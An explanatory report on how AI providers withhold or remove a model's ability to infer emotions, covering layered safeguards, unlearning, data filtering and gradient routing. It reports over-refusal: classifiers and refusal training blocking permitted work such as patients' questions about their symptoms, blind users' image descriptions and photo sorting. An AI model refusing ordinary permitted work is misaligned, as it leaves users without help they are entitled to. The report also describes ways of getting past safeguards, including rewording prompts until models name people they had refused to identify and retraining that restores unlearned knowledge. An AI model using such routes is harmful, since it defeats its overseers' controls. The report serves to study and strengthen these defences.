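Most of the erasures described here also alter activations while the model runs and leave its parameters unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the intervention gets the capability back. This may be acceptable for an assistant on the provider's own servers, but it withholds the capability rather than removing it. For a downloadable model, the developer would have to change the parameters and then find out how much retraining would reverse the change.

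A developer would also have to test separately whether removing the capability harms lawful tasks that may draw on emotion, such as translation. Accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence of how well the assistant does those tasks.

Failing to find a separable part also doesn't prove that separation is impossible. In Michaud and colleagues' small networks, tasks were often entangled after ordinary training but became separable after training with a different objective. Current models may mix emotion inference with lawful skills only because nobody trained them to keep the two separate.

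## Withholding a capability that the model still has

A provider that cannot find a separable part for emotion inference can leave the capability in the model and stop the assistant from using it for employers. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this suppression rather than removal. They argue that many methods developers now use only suppress a capability, so someone who tries hard enough may still get the model to use it.

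### Layers between the question and the answer

The provider could stop the manager's question about the interview video at any of several points.

| Layer | How it could stop the question | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The contract forbids employers to ask it | The provider writes the terms, but the customer has to obey them |
| Account-level access | Only approved customers, such as hospitals, may ask about emotions | The provider |
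| Input types | The assistant does not accept video, or blurs faces | Whoever builds the product |
| Input classifier | A separate program recognises the question and blocks it | Whoever runs the model |
| Routing | A weaker model answers instead | Whoever runs the model |
| System instructions | Standing text tells the model not to judge emotions | Whoever builds the product |
| Refusal training | The model has learned to decline | The model's developer |
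| Output classifier | A separate program checks the answer and holds it back | Whoever runs the model |

Only refusal training changes the model's parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes one case. Testers collected requests for unjustified conclusions about people in photographs, such as a question about someone's personality type. After people reviewed the examples, OpenAI trained the model to briefly refuse such requests. This kind of training mainly weakens the model's tendency to answer, not its capability.

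The other layers don't change the model's parameters. System instructions are among the weakest, because the model processes them as text along with the user's request and may follow the request instead. They still help, though. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better in the company's app, where the instructions include safety rules, than without any instructions.

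Disabling an input type is cruder but harder to evade. The Decoder reported in 2023 that a product based on GPT-4 had started blurring faces and no longer described people. A model that never receives the face cannot interpret it, however the user phrases the question. But an assistant that rejects all video cannot be used for lawful video tasks either, and the manager could still submit a transcript.

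Control of these layers is often divided. Many companies build products on a provider's model through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Such a company writes the system instructions for its product and decides which inputs its users can send, while the provider controls the refusal training and usually the classifiers.

### What providers withhold about people

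OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people in images, guess sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions that the image did not support. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and all requests for unsupported conclusions. Its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0%, but an appendix to OpenAI's report charts how well the model could recognise celebrities and politicians. Anyone who tested only the released product's accuracy might have concluded that the model could not recognise faces.

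OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a later model that also accepts speech. OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people by their voices but to keep naming the source of famous quotations. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%. The model still refused about one in six of the permitted requests in the test.

GPT-4o also had to refuse to guess a speaker's religion, politics, race or sexual preference, which are most of the traits covered by the EU's ban on biometric categorisation. It could answer questions about accents if it hedged. It responded correctly to both kinds of question 84% of the time, up from 60%, but that figure does not distinguish wrongful answers from wrongful refusals. The examples of forbidden inferences do not include emotions, and a voice assistant probably has to notice a speaker's tone to respond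 naturally.

OpenAI still tests these restrictions. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released new voice models in July 2026, testers tried to make them identify speakers and sensitive traits without any safeguards outside the model. These tests show how well the refusal training works by itself, which matters if another safeguard fails.

Anthropic at first relied partly on system instructions. Its *System Prompts* page reproduces one telling Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", even to celebrities. Willison (2024) found the same rule in instructions dated July 2024 and pointed out that they did not apply to the API. A company building its own product on Claude would therefore have lacked this safeguard unless it wrote a similar instruction. Outsiders can check such instructions only in part, because Anthropic publishes one version for its current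 models but also uses unpublished ones, according to its *System prompts* page.

By July 2025, refusal training had apparently taken over some of this work. That month, the blogger minimaxir (2025) sent photographs of public figures to six models through an API. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to name Barack Obama, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models that anyone can download named him. After minimaxir reworded the instructions, Claude and GPT-4.1 correctly named almost all the public figures in the test photographs. Google and its competitors therefore differed more in what they allowed their models to say than in what the models could recognise. The test was informal, used only a handful of pictures, and did not cover emotions.

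Neither a model's answers nor its documentation reliably shows whether a capability is missing or withheld. Mistral Small 3.2, one of the downloadable models, named Obama but, when shown a photograph of the blogger, replied that it could not identify people in images. AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, a page about Amazon's Nova models, first describes identifying people as a capability the models do not support, then adds that they will refuse to do it, which would be unnecessary if they lacked the capability.

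Providers' public commitments on inferring emotions are mainly terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers from inferring anyone's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. They also forbid classifying people by biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. Customers who break the rules may lose access, but they can appeal.

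The wording closely follows Article 5(1)(f), but OpenAI applies it to customers everywhere and does not limit it to biometric data. The manager would therefore break OpenAI's rules by asking about either the video or the chat messages. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, also banned emotion recognition in its terms, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

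A contract does not stop the model from answering. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* mentions "certain technical safeguards" without specifying them, and tells customers to avoid the banned practices. A customer therefore cannot tell from that page whether OpenAI's products would refuse to answer the manager's question or whether OpenAI only forbids asking it.

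### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic used routing on a large scale when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company considered the model's hacking and biology skills too dangerous to release without new safeguards. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request at launch, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

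That arrangement applied to Anthropic's own apps. Developers using Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they switched on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The same safeguard can therefore completely block a request in one product and be only a small inconvenience in another.

Fable 5 still has the withheld capabilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations that defend computer systems. On tests of hacking skills, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers sending that work to Opus 4.8. The company also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Roland and colleagues hope to control access to each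 capability by building models with detachable parts, and Anthropic's classifiers achieve something similar without changing the model.

Routing would only partly work for emotion inference. It works for hacking because Opus 4.8 is much worse at hacking, but even small and old models can infer emotions from text. A provider could instead send the manager's question to a model that receives only a transcript of the video. The answer would then probably fall outside the EU ban.

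Account-level access fits the medical exception better, since a provider could enable emotion inference only for hospitals. But hospitals are also employers, and their managers could use the same account to assess nurses. The provider would therefore still need a rule or a classifier that distinguishes patients from staff.

### Refusing the wrong requests

A safeguard can fail by allowing a prohibited request or by blocking a permitted one. Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, because a classifier scores each request and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks requests.

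Wrongful refusals have harmed blind people. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested a GPT-4V assistant that described photographs. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people's faces looked like. OpenAI decided to develop safeguards that would let the assistant describe faces without naming anyone. It did not settle whether models should infer emotions from images, or whether blind users should get special treatment.

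Broad refusals also block some ordinary work. In a forum post, *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a developer described asking a model to choose photographs showing "the person with grey hair and glasses". The developer only wanted to sort pictures, but the model refused because the request involved real people.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many wrongful refusals when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions because it thought waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. The classifier blocked questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained it on new examples. In tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The new classifier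 still generally caught dangerous requests, so most of the earlier fallbacks had probably been unnecessary. Professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked because the same work can help develop vaccines or weapons.

Emotion inference is a harder case because whether a request is legal depends on who is asking and why. Siddiqui and colleagues want capability controls to hold in every context, partly because users can misrepresent the context. Such a control would also block a therapist who asks whether a patient seems distressed. A safeguard that blocks only illegal requests has to rely on what the user reveals about the setting, so the manager could evade it by leaving out the word "interview".

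### One million requests

Even an accurate safeguard makes many mistakes when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose that an assistant receives one million requests and that 0.1% of them are prohibited. That makes 1,000 prohibited requests and 999,000 permitted ones. If the safeguard misses 2% of the prohibited requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the permitted ones, then

- it answers 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 prohibited requests and refuses the other 980
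- it wrongly refuses 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 permitted requests

It refuses 10,970 requests in total, and only 980 of them, about 9%, were prohibited. In general, if a share p of requests is prohibited, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of refusals that are correct is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Changing the threshold moves the errors from one group to the other. The rates in this table are invented, but they show the size of the effect.

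| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Prohibited requests answered | Permitted requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 5 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 47% |

GPT-4o's scores for identifying speakers correspond to a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. The 17% is the wrong figure for this calculation because the test's permitted requests were unusually similar to its prohibited ones. Most requests to an office assistant have nothing to do with anyone's feelings and should be easy to let through.

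For the same reason, an average false-alarm rate can hide which users are wrongly refused. Suppose 2,000 of the permitted requests concern emotions and have a medical or safety purpose, and the safeguard cannot tell them from prohibited ones. It would refuse 98% of them, or 1,960, but less than 1% of the other permitted requests. The overall rate would still be 1%, but the tool would be almost useless for the people the exceptions are meant to serve.

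The 2% miss rate also covers only a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 35 attempts would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and people learn from failures and from one another, so the chance could be much higher or lower.

Adding a second safeguard would stop more prohibited requests but also add false alarms. If it missed 10% of prohibited requests and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, only 0.1 × 20 = 2 prohibited requests would get past both. But a request that gets past one classifier may well get past the other, in which case the benefit would be smaller. Siddiqui and colleagues still recommend combining several layers because each has different weaknesses.

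### Hosted and downloadable models

Most of these layers depend on the provider running the model on its own servers, where every request passes through its software. The provider can see that one account has made 35 similar attempts and suspend it, or retrain a classifier and replace it for every user at once. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every general method of evading Fable 5's safeguards, so it aims to make such methods slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them widely. At launch, outside testers had found no such method in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic later suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it.

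To detect prohibited uses, a provider needs records of requests. Anthropic keeps all requests to its most capable models for 30 days, including those from business customers, and uses them only for safety purposes. A safeguard meant to protect someone's privacy can therefore also intrude on it. If an employer uploaded a recording of a job interview to such a model, the candidate's face and voice would normally stay on the provider's servers for a month, even if the model refused to answer.

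With an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user runs the software. The developer can supply classifiers, system instructions and logging with the model, but the user can leave them out. The developer cannot suspend an account, replace a faulty classifier or recall copies that users have downloaded. Terms of use still bind the user legally, but the developer will rarely learn of a breach.

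Refusal training does remain in the parameters when a model is downloaded, so it still works for people who use the model unmodified. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that further training can erode it, and they consider control over the original training data the most robust protection for open-weight models. Safeguards may still work where a company hosts an open-weight model for others, because that company can add its own classifiers and monitor its customers. But if the manager's employer downloads a model and runs it on an office computer, the employer decides which safeguards to use, even though it is the one the ban is meant to restrain.

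## Removing a capability from a finished model and testing whether it is gone

A developer who wants to stop an employer from using a downloaded model to infer emotions would have to change the model's parameters so that it loses the capability. Researchers call this *unlearning* when they do it to a finished model, either by training it further or by editing its parameters. It is attractive mainly because pretraining a large model again would cost far more.

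### Two goals in one loss

Unlearning needs two collections of examples. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains what it should keep. The developer then trains the model to minimise

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. α weights the second term. In the simplest version, both terms use the ordinary prediction loss, but the first has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting the texts in the forget set.

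The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They did not remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that doing so was worth the damage to the model's other abilities.

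RMU works on the activation vectors inside the network instead of on its answers. Its two terms, averaged over the tokens in each set, are

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the vector for token t at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training pushes every vector for dangerous text towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot use, while keeping the vectors for harmless text as they were in the original model.

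Suppose each vector has two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, so the target is (3.9, 5.2). A token from a paper on dangerous viruses, with the vector (1, 2), has a forget loss of (1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 18.65. If training also moves an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the retain loss is 0.01. But Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for one model, so this shift adds 12 to the total. Training therefore has to change the vectors for dangerous text a lot while barely changing the rest.

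It partly succeeded. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models, where guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 tasks, and the last four rows are subjects within it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
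| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The overall score fell by only one or two points, but both models lost all the virology the test could detect, including introductory material that a student might ask about. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training loss specifically protected virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar text could reteach the model some of the removed knowledge.

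How much other knowledge a model loses depends on how closely that knowledge is related to the removed subject. When Li and colleagues removed economics from Zephyr-7B, its econometrics score fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%, but when they removed law, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

### How much comes back

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Linear classifiers that used the model's activations to answer the WMDP questions did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. But further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's scores, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from models that anyone can download.

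*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the unlearned Zephyr model more aggressively. By its measurements, RMU had reduced the model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Brief further training on text that did not cover the removed knowledge brought the score back to 61.6%. That text could not have taught the model the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. An adapted version of the automated attack, which left the parameters unchanged, raised the score to 53.9%.

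Another unlearning method resisted the same further training better, with a score of 52.7% afterwards, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to refuse questions about these subjects. Its score returned to 57.0%, which is lower than RMU's, so by this test RMU was no more durable than refusal training, even though it is meant to remove knowledge rather than withhold it.

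*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal more strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer removed this fact from a model, its parameters would be the same as if the year had been 1949, so nobody could work out the year from them. To test for this, Deeb and Roger chose facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, where knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. They made a model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

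Their measure is the unlearned model's score after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method they tested, provided that the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. If the original model scored 62.5%, guessing alone would give a ratio of 40%, and in that case 88% would mean that about four fifths of the knowledge beyond guessing had come back.

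Deeb and Roger also invented birthdays for imaginary people. A model that had never seen these birthdays got at most 31.2% of them right after retraining on a separate set, which confirms that retraining does not teach the missing facts. When they first taught a model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35%. Unlearning therefore looks more durable when researchers remove something they have only just taught the model. Emotion inference is learned mostly in pretraining, and unlearning worked much less well on knowledge acquired there.

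### Stronger methods since 2025

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model to answer as if it lacks a capability does not fully remove that capability. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

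Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial parameters to imitate the outputs of the English-only model, a technique known as *distillation*. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They therefore proposed unlearning a capability first and then distilling the result into a new network. The new network learns the behaviour that the old one still shows, but not the traces of the removed capability hidden in the old parameters.

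Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_new = (1 − a)·θ_unlearned + a·b·N

N is a set of random numbers, b sets their size, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to overwrite. Raising a makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the data.

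Those results come from small models that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, their method made the WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

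Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a way to make unlearning more durable without distillation. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activation vectors. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these dominant directions, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. In their approximation, the share of the change along direction k that T steps of retraining undo is

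1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions before they calculate the forget loss, so that training has to change the others.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the retraining test from Deeb and Roger. "Breaking" in the table is a method that makes the output of the model's neuron layers on dangerous text as different as possible from the original output. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each parameter update.

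| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| Breaking with CIR and the new method | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row shows a large improvement on the 2024 results, although most of it comes from CIR. The new method contributed more on cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after retraining to 31.6%, from 37.2%. Deeb and Roger's figure of 88% no longer describes the best methods.

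These results fall short of permanent removal. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and left other ways of recovering the capability, such as jailbreaks, largely to future work. A loss confined to virology would also barely change the overall MMLU score, as RMU's results on Zephyr-7B showed. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) introduced a method that locates a capability within the network before removing it. The method consistently slowed recovery, but sufficiently strong further training still partly restored the capability.

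### Why emotion inference is a harder target

These experiments removed technical knowledge, dates, a language and some arithmetic. None tried to remove the ability to infer emotions, identities or personal traits, so applying their results to the manager's assistant is an extrapolation. Li and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark by Choi and Na on personal identities in facial recognition systems, but they class it with work on deleting chosen data. Making a system forget certain people is a much smaller change than making it unable to recognise faces.

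The arithmetic experiment is perhaps the closest comparison, because arithmetic is a skill rather than a list of facts. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. Before distillation, the best method left the model with 80% accuracy on the permitted problems and 1.3% on the prohibited ones. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%. A developer can easily sort arithmetic problems into a forget set and a retain set.

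Emotion inference has no such boundary. Li and colleagues could build a forget set for biology from the research papers their questions were based on. People's feelings affect the wording of novels, emails, reviews and court judgments, and much of this text never names an emotion. An angry complaint would belong in the forget set, because the model should not infer that its writer is angry, and also in the retain set, because a customer-service assistant has to answer it well. RMU would then train the model to make its vectors for that complaint meaningless and also to keep them unchanged.

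Translating letters and helping distressed users also depend on recognising emotions. If removing a model's knowledge of law also removed most of its knowledge of jurisprudence, removing emotion inference could similarly damage its ability to do these tasks.

A developer could target only emotion recognition from faces and voices, which is what the EU ban covers in the Commission's interpretation. The forget set could then contain recordings and photographs with emotion labels, and the retain set could contain ordinary text. This seems more promising because the directions for emotions in faces and in text overlap only slightly in the models researchers have examined. But a model may still need to read faces for lawful tasks, such as describing a photograph to a blind person.

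The model might also rebuild the capability from what it keeps, such as its knowledge of how people usually react to broken promises. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists this as something evaluations should check.

Ordinary fine-tuning could restore the capability by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own customer-service records, which are full of anger and relief, might bring back emotion inference without noticing.

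### What a clean test result means

An assessor who wants to know whether an assistant still infers emotions would probably begin with ordinary requests. Suppose the assessor samples 300 realistic requests about employees' feelings, and the assistant does not give a usable answer to any of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

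(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, an assessor who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.1%. At that rate, an assistant would answer about one in every 1,000 prohibited requests. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%.

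The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so 300 rewordings of one question count for much less than 300 different questions. It also assumes that the sample resembles the requests the assistant will receive, that the assistant does not change after the tests or behave differently because it is being tested, and that the assessor recognises every failure. The rule does not cover a manager who keeps rewording a question until one version works, because those requests are not a random sample.

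A failure is easy to recognise when the assistant either answers or declines. It is harder to recognise when the developer says the model has lost the capability, because a model without it will still guess some answers correctly. On 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that only guesses should get about 25% right, usually within 3 points either way. A model that scores 26% may therefore be guessing every time. But that score is also consistent with a model that knows the answers to 5% of the questions and guesses the rest. Such a model would score about 29% on average (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25), which is near the top of the margin of error around 26%.

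Tests of emotion recognition also lack the agreed answer key that biology tests have, because observers' labels often differ from people's own reports of their feelings. Observers' labels are probably the better standard for enforcing a ban, since they are closer to what an employer would receive.

### Trying to bring the capability back

Ordinary requests show only what the model does when nobody tries hard to find the capability. The next step is *elicitation*, a serious attempt to find it by expert prompting or further training. Deeb and Roger match the test to the threat: direct questions for accidental disclosure, a range of attacks for jailbreaks, and retraining for someone who has the parameters. The assessor of a hosted assistant might reasonably concentrate on prompting, but a downloadable model also needs the retraining test.

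A removal should be judged by the strongest recovery of the capability that any tester achieves. Lee and colleagues retrained each model at several learning rates, which set how large the changes to the parameters are, and reported the strongest recovery. The attack on RMU failed when RMU's developers tried it but succeeded when Łucki and colleagues did, which illustrates how much the result depends on the tester's skill.

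The assessor also needs to limit how much data and computing power can be used to try to restore the capability. Roland and colleagues used 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, per capability for every model and method. They warn that someone with much more data or computing power could partly train a capability even into a model that had never learned it. Every model would therefore fail a legal test that required the capability to be impossible for anyone to bring back.

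Deeb and Roger's retraining test would not work well for emotions. It relies on facts where knowing one does not help in guessing another, and they acknowledge that this rules out skills such as programming. Likewise, a few hundred labelled stories about anger and shame would teach a model something about the next story, so a higher score after retraining could come from either recovered ability or new learning.

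To tell recovery from new learning, the assessor would have to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the capability. If the unlearned model improves much faster, the developer has only suppressed the capability, while if both improve at the same speed, there is little sign that any of it remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) made this comparison for medical knowledge, using models with 1.8 billion parameters. A model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens of medical text to recover than a model trained without the medical tokens, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained without whole medical documents. The gap widened as models grew, so results from small models may make unlearning look more durable than it would be in large ones.

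For emotion inference, the comparison model may not exist. A developer would have to train it on text from which nobody could learn how people feel, and still make it fluent enough to compare with the assistant. A developer that managed this could release the comparison model and would not need unlearning.

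## Training a model without a capability or with it in a detachable part

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning an unwanted capability. The simplest method is *data filtering*, which means leaving selected material out of the training data. A newer method trains the model on all the material, but confines what it learns from some of it to parts that the developer can later switch off. Both methods have worked fairly well for subjects such as virology, but nobody appears to have tested either on emotion inference.

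### Leaving material out of the training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to contain little information that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a separate language model to list the key terms in about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

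The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated knowledge or common sense, but acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Such filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the project caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

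Filters can also remove single words and phrases. A document filter has to keep or drop a whole news report about Syria, even if only a few sentences discuss a disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports attempts to train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters that know biology but not medicine. In one version, the researchers replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. The largest of these models predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th.

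That comparison favours token filtering, because its training never rewards a model for producing the hidden words. The researchers therefore also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects. However, filtering became much less effective when the researchers even slightly increased the number of errors in an accurate set of labels.

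Several large developers say they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and describes filters tailored to individual harms as future work.

### Retraining a filtered model

The effects of filtering last longer than those of most unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on text about the removed subject, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

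Filtering training data can be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences, the largest with 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But about $80 of computing time restored what the largest model had lost, and they estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100.

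O'Brien and colleagues think that finding the data to retrain a model may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, since the data they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000. This obstacle would not stop someone from retraining a model to infer emotions, because anyone can collect online posts in which people name their own emotions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pretraining. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

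| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Recovery took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression harmed the model's performance in biology less than token filtering did. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels. The 300 million tokens in the earlier experiment are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to difficult factual questions, while this experiment measured how well the model predicted medical articles. A model can probably get better at that partly by learning their writing style.

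### Sending what a model learns into chosen parts

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed limiting which parts of the network each example can change. The *gradient* is the list of numbers, one per parameter, that tells the training program how to lower the loss. In a simple form of gradient routing, the program multiplies each of these numbers by 1 or 0, depending on the example's label:

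new θⱼ = θⱼ − η · mⱼ · gⱼ

Here θⱼ is one parameter, gⱼ is its gradient, η is the step size, and mⱼ is 1 if this kind of example may change the parameter and 0 otherwise. Suppose a shared parameter is 2.00, its gradient is 0.5 and η is 0.1. An ordinary example moves the parameter to 1.95, while an example labelled "biology" leaves it at 2.00 and changes only the parameters set aside for biology. After training, the developer sets the biology parameters to zero.

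Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less computing power.

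### How the detachable modules work

The experimental models built by Roland and colleagues have several detachable parts, so a developer can choose which restricted subjects each customer gets. Each layer has a large *core*, which is always on, and one small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the parts that are on:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

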